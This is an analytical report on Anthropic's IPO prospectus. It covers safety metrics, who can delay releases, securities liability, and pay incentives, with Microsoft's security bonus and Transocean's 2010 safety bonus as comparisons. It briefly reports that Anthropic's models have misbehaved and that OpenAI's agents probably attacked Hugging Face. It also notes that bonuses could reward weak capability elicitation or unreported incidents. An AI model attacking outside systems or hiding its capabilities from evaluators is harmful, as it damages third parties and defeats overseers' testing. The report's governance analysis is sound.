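In the example, the share ranges from 3% to over 11% without any change in anyone's commitment to safety. Anthropic's sample could have overstated or understated the share. For instance, Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, so a week just before that date might include an unusual amount of testing. The company could remove most of this doubt by fixing the definition in advance and publishing the share for every week of the year.

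The 6% gives only a rough idea of spending. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $540 million. Safety computing presumably cost much less, since much of the capacity served customers. Total safety spending could still be higher, because it also includes salaries and outside testing.

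### Who can delay a release

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) describes the release process set out in the filing. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Sharma mentions no test result that would oblige the company to take any of these steps, and argues that boards should specify in advance what evidence triggers a pause.

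Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq, where the shares are listed, doesn't require such a committee, so Anthropic deserves credit for setting one up. But overseeing safety is different from approving releases. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. The full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other AI systems.

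The trust also has indirect power because it elects most of the directors and can remove them. It could replace a board that tolerated reckless releases, though probably too late to stop the first one. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that they and the employees can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement because, as Sharma explains, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the case. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that KSL reports, that stake would cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

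Anyone who wants to delay a release will also face commercial pressure. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks it means that Anthropic will accept embedded assessors but won't slow down alone.

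Sharma suggests that companies test their resolve by calculating what a 90-day delay would do to their cash, customer obligations and pay. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's computing agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX alone about $9.3 billion during a 90-day delay. Existing models would continue to earn money in the meantime, so this is not the net cost of waiting. But it does suggest why even a strong formal power to delay might be difficult to use.

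### The SEC's guidance on metrics

Companies publish many metrics that accounting rules do not define, such as monthly users or sales per square foot. In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on using these metrics in the part of a filing where management discusses the company's results. The SEC asks companies to define each metric clearly and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. Companies should also consider whether readers need to know the estimates or assumptions behind the metric.

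If the company changes its method, the SEC asks it to consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The company may also need to recast earlier figures so that readers can compare them with the new ones. Recasting figures would likewise help readers follow Anthropic's automation index or its risk ratings. The guidance could also cover safety metrics, since the SEC's examples go beyond sales and customers to include energy use and the number of data breaches.

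Run-rate revenue is an example of this kind of disclosure. The National Law Review explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If usage fees were $5 billion over those 28 days and subscription fees were $1 billion a month, run-rate revenue would be 5 × 13 + 1 × 12, or $77 billion a year. The National Law Review warned that the metric could confuse investors, because it would run to the end of October while the accounts ended in September.

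The actual run rate on 31 October was $81 billion, according to The Business Times. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Readers can see why the run rate is higher because Anthropic published the formula, which projects a year from the latest four weeks of usage, and business was growing quickly.

To describe the 6% figure equally well, Anthropic would have to say which work counts as safety, why it picked that week and whether its managers use the share to make decisions. For the estimate of 5% to 7%, it would have to explain how it identifies customers who break its terms. But the guidance explains how to present a metric that a company has chosen to report. It does not list safety metrics that every AI developer must publish, so a developer that gives no figure for safety spending has no definition or method to explain.

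### Liability, audit and caveats

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over the registration statement. They must show that, when it took effect, it misstated a material fact or omitted one that was required or needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers need not prove that the company was careless or intended to deceive them. Directors and the underwriting banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

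If a safety claim in the prospectus proved false and the shares had fallen from $83 to $60 by the time investors sued, damages could reach $23 a share. The total would be about $26 billion if the buyers of all 1.127 billion shares still held them and joined the case. The company could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had causes other than the false claim.

Liability under Section 11 depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect, so a company has good reason to resolve contradictions before then. Anthropic reversed its position on its threshold for automated research only days after METR's November report. Whatever the reason for the change, a prospectus that contradicted the company's own view of its models on the effective date would have created a legal risk.

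An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and the notes to them, but not the share of code written by Claude, the estimate of revenue from rule-breakers or a statement about how a model behaves. Underwriters can ask the auditor for a "comfort letter" about other numbers, but it normally covers only those that the auditor can trace to the company's accounting records.

The SEC doesn't vouch for the figures in Anthropic's S-1, and the cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff may ask a company to support a claim or explain a metric, and The National Law Review notes that companies often revise their drafts in response. The underwriters have the strongest incentive to examine a safety claim because they may have to pay for an error, but they rarely publish what they find.

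Courts may find that a forecast was not misleading if specific warnings came with it. A separate federal law also protects forecasts, but not those made in a company's first public offering. Warnings offer much less protection for a claim about the past or present. If Anthropic had told investors that its biology filters had worked without a gap over the past year, the eleven-month gap it disclosed in August would have made that statement false, and a general warning that safeguards can fail would not have corrected it.

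In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, a federal appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as a mere possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic avoids this problem in its first risk factor by stating that its models have misbehaved and may do so again. The phrase "potential model awareness" is closer to being misleading, although Anthropic had discussed the issue openly in other documents.

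Statements of opinion follow a different rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *Omnicare* (2015). A company that writes "we believe the risk is low" is not liable just because the risk turns out to be high. It can be liable if it did not hold that belief, if the sentence contains a false fact, or if the statement is misleading because it omits something about the basis for the belief. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful although its lawyers have advised otherwise. By analogy, a developer that told investors its safety tests were sound could be liable if its own evaluators had just told it the opposite.

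Section 11 does not apply to blog posts or system cards. Investors misled by those would generally have to sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule and show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Repeating the 6% figure in the prospectus would therefore have increased Anthropic's legal exposure.

### Candour or legal protection

The risk section took up about 80 of the 261 pages (31%) in the main body of the draft Anthropic prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, it took up about 38 of 277 pages (14%). The difference may mean that Anthropic is unusually honest about the dangers of its technology. Before the public filing, The State of AI said that discussing existential risk had long done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for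 what it says in a prospectus.

The risk section may instead be long because lawyers write such sections to protect the company. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Length is weak evidence for either view, because an honest company and a defensive one would both have reason to write a long section.

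The content is more informative. Anthropic estimates that up to 7% of revenue came from customers who broke the rules, which is specific and unflattering. A purely defensive company could have written only that some customers "may" violate its terms. Anthropic also says candidly that its models have already misbehaved, though the Alphabet and Facebook rulings gave it a legal reason to word it that way. But Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

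Companies have a legal reason to make their warnings specific, because a specific warning protects them better than a vague one. They have less legal reason to publish safety measurements, because a claim that safeguards stop 99% of attacks can be proved wrong, while a warning that they may fail almost never can. Even a company that sincerely wanted to inform its investors would therefore probably publish a prospectus with many pages of warnings and few safety figures.

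Anthropic's regular reports as a public company will provide better evidence. If it keeps publishing the share of revenue from rule-breaking customers, calculated the same way, even when the share rises, it will be hard to explain the disclosures as legal protection alone.

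## Pay at AI developers and its links to safety results

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose how it pays its top executives. Its board can make a bonus or share award depend on a safety metric. Microsoft has done this for cybersecurity since 2024, while press accounts of Anthropic's filing describe no such condition. Executives at both companies can receive most of their pay in shares, so the share price matters far more to them than a typical bonus.

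### Anthropic's executive awards

*Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (NDTV Profit) gives three executives' pay for 2025. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met, and an option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

| 2025 pay | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|
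| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | none |
| Options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | none |
| Other, including personal security | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

Apart from rounding, the items add up to the totals, so none of the three can have received a cash bonus in 2025, whether for a safety result or anything else. Dario Amodei's total was in the middle of the range for technology chief executives, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026).

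The stock units carry two conditions, according to Financial Express (2026). The first is continued service. One-twelfth of the Amodeis' June 2025 award fell due on 20 February 2026, and further instalments follow every quarter. The second is that the registration statement for the public offering must take effect. Accountants call this a performance condition, meaning a result that must be achieved before the award pays out, but the result here is a stock market listing. The condition was met on 18 November and did not depend on how Anthropic's models scored on that year's safety tests. Three of the twelve instalments should have fallen due by that date, which for each of the Amodeis is about 429,000 shares, worth $35.6 million at the offer price of $83.

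Neither NDTV Profit nor Financial Express mentions a safety condition on these awards or on the ones that followed in 2026. A press summary might omit a minor criterion, but it would be odd to omit one that could cancel the awards. Each of the Amodeis received another 2.37 million units in February 2026 and 537,430 in July. Including the 2025 award, each has been awarded 4.63 million units, worth $384 million at the offer price if all of them vest. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that value by about $38 million, or 28 times the current annual salary of $1.38 million.

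The founders' existing holdings matter even more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) cites Forbes calculations that put Dario Amodei's 1.3% stake and other wealth at $19.8 billion, so a 10% fall in their value would cost him nearly $2 billion. He wrote in January 2026 that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Counting only the 20% he would keep, he would still lose about $400 million.

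Share ownership can encourage safety, because a serious accident would probably hurt the share price. Anthropic forbids its executives to hedge against a fall in the price or to use their shares as security for loans. But the price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that the company loses customers or has to pay fines or damages, while delaying a release can cost shareholders money immediately.

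The executives' severance terms would give some financial protection to one who lost the job for holding back a profitable model. Under agreements from October 2026, either of the Amodeis would receive 24 months of salary, about $2.8 million, and another year of vesting on time-based awards if dismissed without cause. Financial Express mentions no equivalent for the staff who run the safety tests.

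Anthropic also gives shares to some of the people who oversee its executives. From the 2027 annual meeting, each outside director will receive $325,000 in stock and $100,000 in cash a year, so about three-quarters of the basic fee will be in shares. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, also chairs its compensation committee, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports, so he is well placed to propose linking pay to safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee instead of shares. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which is sensible because their main power is to replace directors.

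### What employees stand to gain

Anthropic's employees hold stock units with the same two conditions, and most must work four years to earn them in full. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company would have booked $2.9 billion for these units if the offering had closed on 30 June, with another $23.7 billion to book later. Until November, a safety finding serious enough to delay the offering would therefore also have delayed the employees' shares, presumably including those of the people who ran the tests.

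No public document shows that staff pay changed a safety test result. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, so it disclosed at least one result that might have unsettled them. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company has worried about the effect of sudden wealth on its staff, and quotes its wish to avoid "being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals".

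OpenAI employees' pay also depends heavily on the company's value. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that the company's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of about 4,000. A few very large awards to sought-after researchers could raise this average well above what a typical employee receives.

Suppose an employee holds $1.5 million in OpenAI stock and can earn a hypothetical $30,000 bonus for meeting a safety goal. If postponing a release lowers the company's value by 10%, the employee loses $150,000, five times the bonus. A single employee can rarely delay a release, and a company's value depends on much more than its next model. But when nearly everyone involved in the decision would lose money from a delay, a person who argues for one is less likely to find support.

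Stock can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose stock they had already earned unless they signed a lasting promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back such stock, and the company dropped the terms. Even if never carried out, such a threat could keep a former safety researcher from saying publicly that a test was inadequate.

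OpenAI has since postponed its own public offering until 2027. It cited growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one of the reasons, according to Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Software Claude* (2026). Its staff must therefore wait longer to sell their shares freely on an exchange, so safety concerns, or at least investors' perception of them, can also cost employees money.

### Microsoft's security bonus

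In April 2024 a US government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese hacking group's theft of American officials' email in 2023. Microsoft announced in May that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July, one-third of the individual performance part of each leader's bonus would depend solely on how the board's compensation committee judged that person's work on cybersecurity.

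The bonus concerns the security of Microsoft's products and networks, so it provides little information about whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or follows instructions. But it is an example of what happens when a large technology company chooses a risk, gives it a weight in the bonus and names someone to judge performance.

*Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, gives the two parts of Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus for the year to June 2025.

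| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score (100% = target) | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 70% | 117% | 81.9% |
| Operational assessment | 30% | 151.67% | 45.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 127.4% |

Nadella received a bonus of $9.5 million, so his target must have been about $7.5 million. If security made up a third of the operational part, it accounted for 10% of the target bonus, or $750,000. His total pay that year was $96.5 million, most of it in shares, so scoring zero on security instead of meeting the target would have reduced his pay by less than 1%. For other senior executives, the operational part makes up 50% of the target bonus, so security would account for about 17%.

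The scores are consistent with equal weighting of three groups of operational goals. Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a profile of another Microsoft executive, lists the groups as security; product, customers and stakeholders; and culture. It puts Althoff's operational score at 156.67%, which is the average of three whole-number scores that add up to 470. Similarly, three whole-number scores that add up to 455 average 151.67.

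A combined score gives little information about performance on any one group of goals. Althoff's bonus was capped at twice the target. If each group of goals has the same cap, Nadella's security score could have been anything from 55% to 200%, with his scores for products and culture making up the difference. The committee may have thought Microsoft's security was excellent, or it may have been dissatisfied with security and scored him highly for the other two. Fintool's summary gives no separate score for security.

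People outside the boardroom can roughly reproduce the 117% for the financial part by comparing Microsoft's revenue and operating income with the targets, but they can't recompute the 151.67%, which rests more on judgement. Judgement has advantages here, since a year without a known breach may just be lucky, and a fixed formula would reward that luck. Microsoft also counted 11 of its 12 board nominees in 2025 as independent of the company, though independent directors can still depend on managers for most of what they know about security.

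Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) says the company dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its most important security work. This figure measures effort, so outsiders can learn little from it about Microsoft's progress. The company has published more specific measures elsewhere, such as how many accounts use sign-in methods that resist phishing, but a reader cannot tell how much these influenced the bonus.

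The committee's largest known pay cut over security came before the formula applied. For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the company's security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, though his total pay still rose that year, to $79.1 million. The cut of roughly $5.5 million was more than three times the most he could lose under the later security component, which ranges from zero to $1.5 million. But this discretionary cut happened only because he volunteered, and a board cannot count on that.

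A test of the formula came in July 2025, the first month of Microsoft's next financial year, when attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to break into organisations around the world. Nadella's pay for that year fell to $90.6 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the smaller bonus to falling revenue at the games division Xbox and does not mention security. A games website would focus on Xbox, so the omission is only weak evidence that the attack had no effect on his bonus.

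### What US rules let outsiders see

Under the rules that applied to Microsoft's 2025 pay report, a listed company must explain the pay of its chief executive, finance chief and three other highest-paid executive officers. It must describe performance targets that are material to their pay. It may withhold the level of a target if publishing it would cause competitive harm, but must then explain how difficult the target is to reach.

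A developer might promise its chief executive a bonus if attackers succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts on its model. It could try to keep the 1% figure secret by arguing that disclosure would teach rivals about its defences. Investors would then know that the bonus depended on security and that the company considered the target demanding, but they could not judge the target for themselves. After the committee paid the bonus, investors would also have trouble telling whether security had been good that year or the target had been lenient.

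The disclosure rules cover only a few senior people, which is a larger gap for safety purposes. A company could pay the head of its testing team a bonus for every model that ships on time without disclosing it, unless that person is a named executive. The most damaging conflict of interest could therefore be among staff whose pay never appears in a filing.

Private companies such as OpenAI do not have to publish these reports. Anthropic published one in its prospectus and did not claim to be an "emerging growth company", which would have allowed it to disclose less. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, listed its shares only in June 2026, so its first annual statement on executive pay should follow in 2027. In December 2022, Alphabet awarded its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shares, 60% of which depended on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compared with those of other large companies. Facebook,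 now Meta, told staff in 2019 that their bonuses would depend partly on progress with major social issues, a goal too broad for an outsider to score. These two examples do not show how the companies set pay in 2026.

US rules also require listed companies to recover some executive pay after an accounting restatement, in which a company corrects a material error in its published accounts. The company must take back any pay its executive officers received over the previous three financial years beyond what they would have earned under the corrected figures, even if they did nothing wrong. The rule covers only pay that depends on financial measures, including the share price.

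If corrected accounts lowered Nadella's financial score from 117% to 100%, Microsoft would have to recover about $0.9 million of his bonus. If his security score had been 150% and a hidden breach later showed that he deserved 50%, he would have been overpaid by $750,000, but the rule would not require Microsoft to recover it. A company can choose to adopt a stricter policy.

According to Financial Express, Anthropic's policy also allows recovery after a financial restatement. The federal rule would probably not cover the executives' stock units, because the units depend on continued service and a public offering, which are not financial measures. The executives would keep the units even if Anthropic later found that a safety result it published during the offering was wrong.

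The SEC has been reconsidering its disclosure rules. It held a public discussion of executive pay reporting in June 2025, and in January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on the wider set of rules for company filings. He wants companies to disclose less information that investors do not need. Shorter reports might make a security score easier to find, but they might also give companies a reason to leave it out.

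### The case for safety-linked pay

The best argument for tying executives' pay to safety is that their pay already rewards growth. An executive with hundreds of millions of dollars in shares has a strong interest in the next release, and a board that rewards only growth favors it over safety. Windows Central lists more than 100 million monthly users for Microsoft's Copilot apps and 15% revenue growth among the achievements credited to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2025. A security goal at least makes pay depend on a competing result as well.

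Tying bonuses to security also forces directors to discuss it every year and put a number on it. This may matter more than the money, especially if the board publishes the number. Lower-level managers tend to notice what their superiors are held accountable for, and a security team that needs a product delayed is more likely to get the delay if the executive in charge of the product would lose part of a bonus over a breach.

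As a financial counterweight, though, Microsoft's version is tiny. Nadella's 2025 pay allows a comparison with two stricter designs, both invented.

| Design | Cost to Nadella of a zero score on security | Share of 2025 pay |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the operational part (compared with a target score) | $0.75 million | 0.8% |
| A zero cancels the whole cash bonus | $9.5 million | 9.8% |
| A zero cancels half of the year's share awards | $42.1 million | 43.6% |

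Only the last design comes close in size to the executive's financial interest in growth. But $42 million also gives an executive a strong reason to influence the score, such as by choosing an easier test or withholding information from the compensation committee. Goodhart's law applies more strongly as the reward grows. A board that wants a strong link between pay and safety therefore needs both a good measure and a judge whom the executive does not control. Even an honest judge cannot fix a bonus that counts the wrong thing, as the oil driller Transocean's 2010 safety bonus did.

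Some of the metrics that AI developers publish would make particularly poor pay targets. A bonus for keeping models below a capability threshold would reward weak attempts to elicit that capability. A bonus for a low number of reported incidents would reward people for not reporting them. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and such a bonus would have reduced the pay of the people who disclosed it. A board could more safely reward executives for fixing problems that outsiders had found, and let the outsiders decide when a problem was fixed. This would miss dangers that nobody had found yet, but executives could not improve the result by looking less hard for problems.

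Anthropic's faulty biology filter went unnoticed for eleven months, so an annual bonus for good safeguards could easily have paid out before anyone knew about the gap. A board could defer the bonus for two or three years and cancel it if such a problem came to light. Canceling an unpaid bonus is also much simpler than recovering one already paid.

### The pay of safety staff

Unlike the executives, the people who run the tests produce the evidence that everyone else relies on. If they earn more when a model launches, they have a reason to pass it. Paying them more for high safety scores creates nearly the same problem, since they can raise the score by making the test easier. A bonus for each model they block would encourage false alarms. The safest course is to pay them the same whatever they find. Under international standards in place since 2009, banks should pay their risk staff independently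 of the businesses those staff oversee.

A fixed salary only partly separates evaluators' pay from a launch at a company where a typical package includes a large amount of stock. An evaluator with $1.5 million in shares has a financial interest in the launch even without a launch bonus. The company could pay evaluators more in cash and less in stock, or let them sell their shares on a schedule fixed in advance. It could also guarantee them a year of vesting if they lose their jobs after a disputed finding. Anthropic already offers that guarantee to executives dismissed without cause.

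Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares has drawbacks. It is expensive for a company that spends heavily on computing, and evaluators would miss out on the gains that make their colleagues rich, so some of the best would probably move to teams that build models. Evaluators might also lose influence if colleagues saw them as outsiders with nothing to lose from a delayed release.

Some safety roles need more independence than others. An engineer who builds a filter that blocks weapons requests can reasonably receive a bonus based on how well it works, as long as someone else measures its performance. The case for fixed pay is strongest for the person who measures the filter and for anyone who can decide that the result is good enough. In a small team, one person may both build and measure the filter, and the company then has to choose between rewarding that person for improving it and trusting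 their report that it has improved.

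## Transocean's 2010 safety bonus

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it for BP, exploded. Eleven workers died, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor. Less than a year later, in the proxy statement it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, Transocean cited its own safety statistics and wrote that "we recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", and its executives received a safety bonus for 2010.

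More is known about this bonus than about Microsoft's security bonus, because SEC staff questioned Transocean about its figures for nearly seven months.

### How the formula handled the disaster

Safety made up 25% of each executive's target bonus, split equally between two measures. Transocean (2011) explained both in a letter to the SEC. The first was an injury rate:

injury rate = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

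A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year. An incident is recordable if it causes a death, keeps someone from doing some or all of their normal work, or requires medical treatment beyond first aid. Each incident counts once, so a death raises the rate as much as a cut that needs stitches.

The second measure, which Transocean had designed itself, was meant to correct for this:

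severity rate = severity points × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Each incident was scored by the harm it could have caused: 1 point for an injury needing first aid, 3 for medical treatment, 5 for restricted work, 7 for a short absence, 15 for a long absence, and 30 for a death. A heavy tool that fell from a great height could therefore score highly even if it hit nobody. Rig managers filled in the incident reports, and the company reviewed their scores.

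| | Target | 2010 result | Payout by formula | Payout after the board's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Severity rate | 38.0 | 35.35 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety overall | | | 115% | 67.4% |

Safety made up a quarter of the target bonus and paid out at 67.4%, which came to about 17% of the total target. The executives' total payout was 44.8% of target, so safety supplied more than a third of it. The rest came from launching a new business software system, since the company had missed its goals for cash flow and the cost of new rigs.

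These figures include the disaster, but it barely changed the company's overall rate. Transocean gave the Deepwater Horizon 383 severity points for 113,032 hours of work, a rate of 677.7. The rate for all its other rigs combined was 33.5, according to a second letter from Transocean (2011). The Deepwater Horizon's rate was thus about 20 times that of the rest of the fleet, but the rig accounted for only 0.3% of the hours worked, so it raised the overall rate by less than two points.

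The severity payout would have fallen to zero only if the overall rate had exceeded 45.6. If each death scores 30 points and nothing else changes, 77 of Transocean's 79 employees on the rig could have died and its executives would still have received about half the target payout for severity. The severity rate covers only Transocean's own staff, so it excluded the two contractors who died, and neither measure counts spilled oil.

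### The "best year" claim

Figures that Transocean sent to the SEC for the four years in which it had tracked both measures give the claim mixed support.

| Year | Employees killed | Injury rate | Severity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0 | 0.90 | 32.79 |
| 2008 | 2 | 0.86 | 34.01 |
| 2009 | 4 | 0.77 | 41.49 |
| 2010 | 9 | 0.74 | 35.35 |

The injury rate was the lowest since at least 2000. It fell every year while the number of deaths rose. However, four years are too few to establish a pattern, and a merger had enlarged the workforce from 2008. The severity rate had been lower in both 2007 and 2008. Transocean explained that it changed its method in 2009 and no longer gave credit for factors that had made an incident less dangerous. Under the new method, the 2008 severity rate would have been about 43.5, which makes 2010 look better. The company gave no restated figure for 2007. The original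 proxy statement made the claim without giving shareholders this history.

In April 2011 the SEC (2011) asked Transocean for the basis of the claim. Transocean supplied the data but declined in June to publish it, arguing that it was not material to shareholders. By August, Transocean (2011) had dropped the "best year" sentence from its proposed new text and stated only that it had lowered both rates. SEC staff still wanted the company to publish the past figures and the comparison between rigs, and in November Transocean (2011) agreed to amend its annual report. The revised passage gives three years of figures and the range of severity rates across rigs, "from a low of zero to a high of 677.7", but does not name the rig with the highest rate.

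The board's compensation committee could override the formula after a death, but the plan did not require it to. The committee cancelled the whole safety component for 2008, when two employees died, and the executives' entire bonus for 2009, when four died. For 2010, when nine died, it cancelled only the half that depended on the injury rate, as the chief executive, Steven Newman, had recommended. That half had the lower score, and cancelling the severity half instead would have left a safety payout of 47.6%. Transocean later conceded to the SEC that the committee "may not have applied its discretion consistently".

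Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) called the safety claim "ludicrous" and reported that five executives had received $898,282 in bonuses, a quarter of it tied to safety. Safety made up a quarter of the target bonus, but the amounts in Transocean's letter show that the five received $335,771 for safety, or 37% of the total. The environmental group SkyTruth allowed that the claim might be statistically correct, but its *Transocean* (2011) urged the executives to give their whole bonuses to charities in the Gulf region.

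Within days of the filing, the five said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the families of the eleven dead. gCaptain reported that Newman apologised and said the company had never meant to diminish the effect of the tragedy. Offshore (2011) put the donation at more than $250,000. Barr (2011), in *Transocean’s safety-bonus buffoonery*, objected that this was only a fraction of what they had received. Two former executives, who had earned about $47,000 in safety bonuses between them, were not among the donors.

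### Personal safety and process safety

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts and blows from dropped objects, which are common and usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and pressures, where failures are rare but can kill everyone nearby.

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety. In 2012 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that BP and Transocean had not effectively applied that lesson offshore before the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

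The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. That day, the crew also tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. The pressure readings indicated that it was not, but the people in charge explained them away and accepted the test as a success. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the visit, found that the managers had paid close attention to hazards such as falls but had not probed the test.

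The injury rate could not have revealed this danger, because gloves and handrails prevent injuries without making the cement any stronger. A company also can't rely on counting disasters, because there are too few. Suppose each of 130 rigs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout in a year. The chance of a year without one is 0.999¹³⁰, or 88%. If careless management doubles the risk on every rig, that chance is still 77%, so most years would look equally safe under good and bad management.

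Injury rates have some value. The safety pioneer Herbert Heinrich argued in 1931 that minor and major accidents share causes, so preventing minor ones also prevents major ones. This is plausible for falls, where luck often decides whether someone gets a bruise or breaks their neck. Transocean's severity rate was a reasonable attempt to capture such near misses. But the company's example of how it scored them was a dropped object, whose weight and height could be entered into a calculator, and a misread pressure test can't be scored that way.

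Behaviour metrics for AI models can have the same weakness. A successor to GPT-6 Cyber could beat that model's 99.93% score for staying within bounds by committing fewer trivial violations, even if it were more likely to carry out a very damaging attack.

### A bonus for one task out of several

Even a perfectly accurate injury rate could make a disaster more likely if the company paid for it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a manager earns

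pay = *a* + *b* × *x*

where *a* is a fixed salary, *x* is a measured result and *b* is the extra pay for each unit of that result. Suppose *x* is the reduction in minor injuries. The manager divides limited time between preventing injuries, which raises *x*, and preventing blowouts, which doesn't. An extra hour on injuries raises pay in proportion to *b*, while an extra hour on blowouts earns nothing. Raising *b* therefore draws time away from blowouts. If preventing blowouts matters enough, the company may do best with a small *b*, or with none at all, even though it can measure injuries well.

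The conclusion depends on the assumptions that people do some useful work without a bonus, out of conscience, professional pride or fear of dismissal, and that the tasks compete for effort. If an hour spent inspecting equipment prevented both injuries and blowouts, a bonus for fewer injuries could also help prevent blowouts.

False reporting makes the problem worse. In a hypothetical example, a rig manager earns $2,000 for each reported injury below ten a year and has 40 hours a month for safety work. Every ten hours a month moved from preventing blowouts to preventing injuries results in one fewer injury a year.

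| Manager's choice | Hours on injuries | Hours on blowouts | Actual injuries | Reported injuries | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides time evenly and reports honestly | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | $4,000 |
| Neglects blowouts | 40 | 0 | 6 | 6 | $8,000 |
| Divides time evenly but hides three injuries | 20 | 20 | 8 | 5 | $10,000 |

Hiding injuries pays the manager best and takes no extra time, but the company loses three chances to learn what went wrong. The manager can keep an injury off the record without lying outright, by persuading the injured worker to accept first aid instead of seeing a doctor.

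In July 2010, The New York Times reported on a survey that Lloyd's Register had carried out for Transocean shortly before the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Some of the rig's crew feared reprisals for reporting problems, and workers said that people entered fake data in a system for tracking safety. However, no public document shows that bonuses led Transocean's staff to hide injuries in 2010.

### Evidence from other companies

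In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that just over half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms, used environmental and social measures in setting their chief executives' pay. Only about a quarter of those companies disclosed how much weight the measures carried, and fewer still gave enough detail about targets and results for outsiders to check. In almost all cases, outsiders could not tell whether the measures gave executives a real incentive or just raised their pay.

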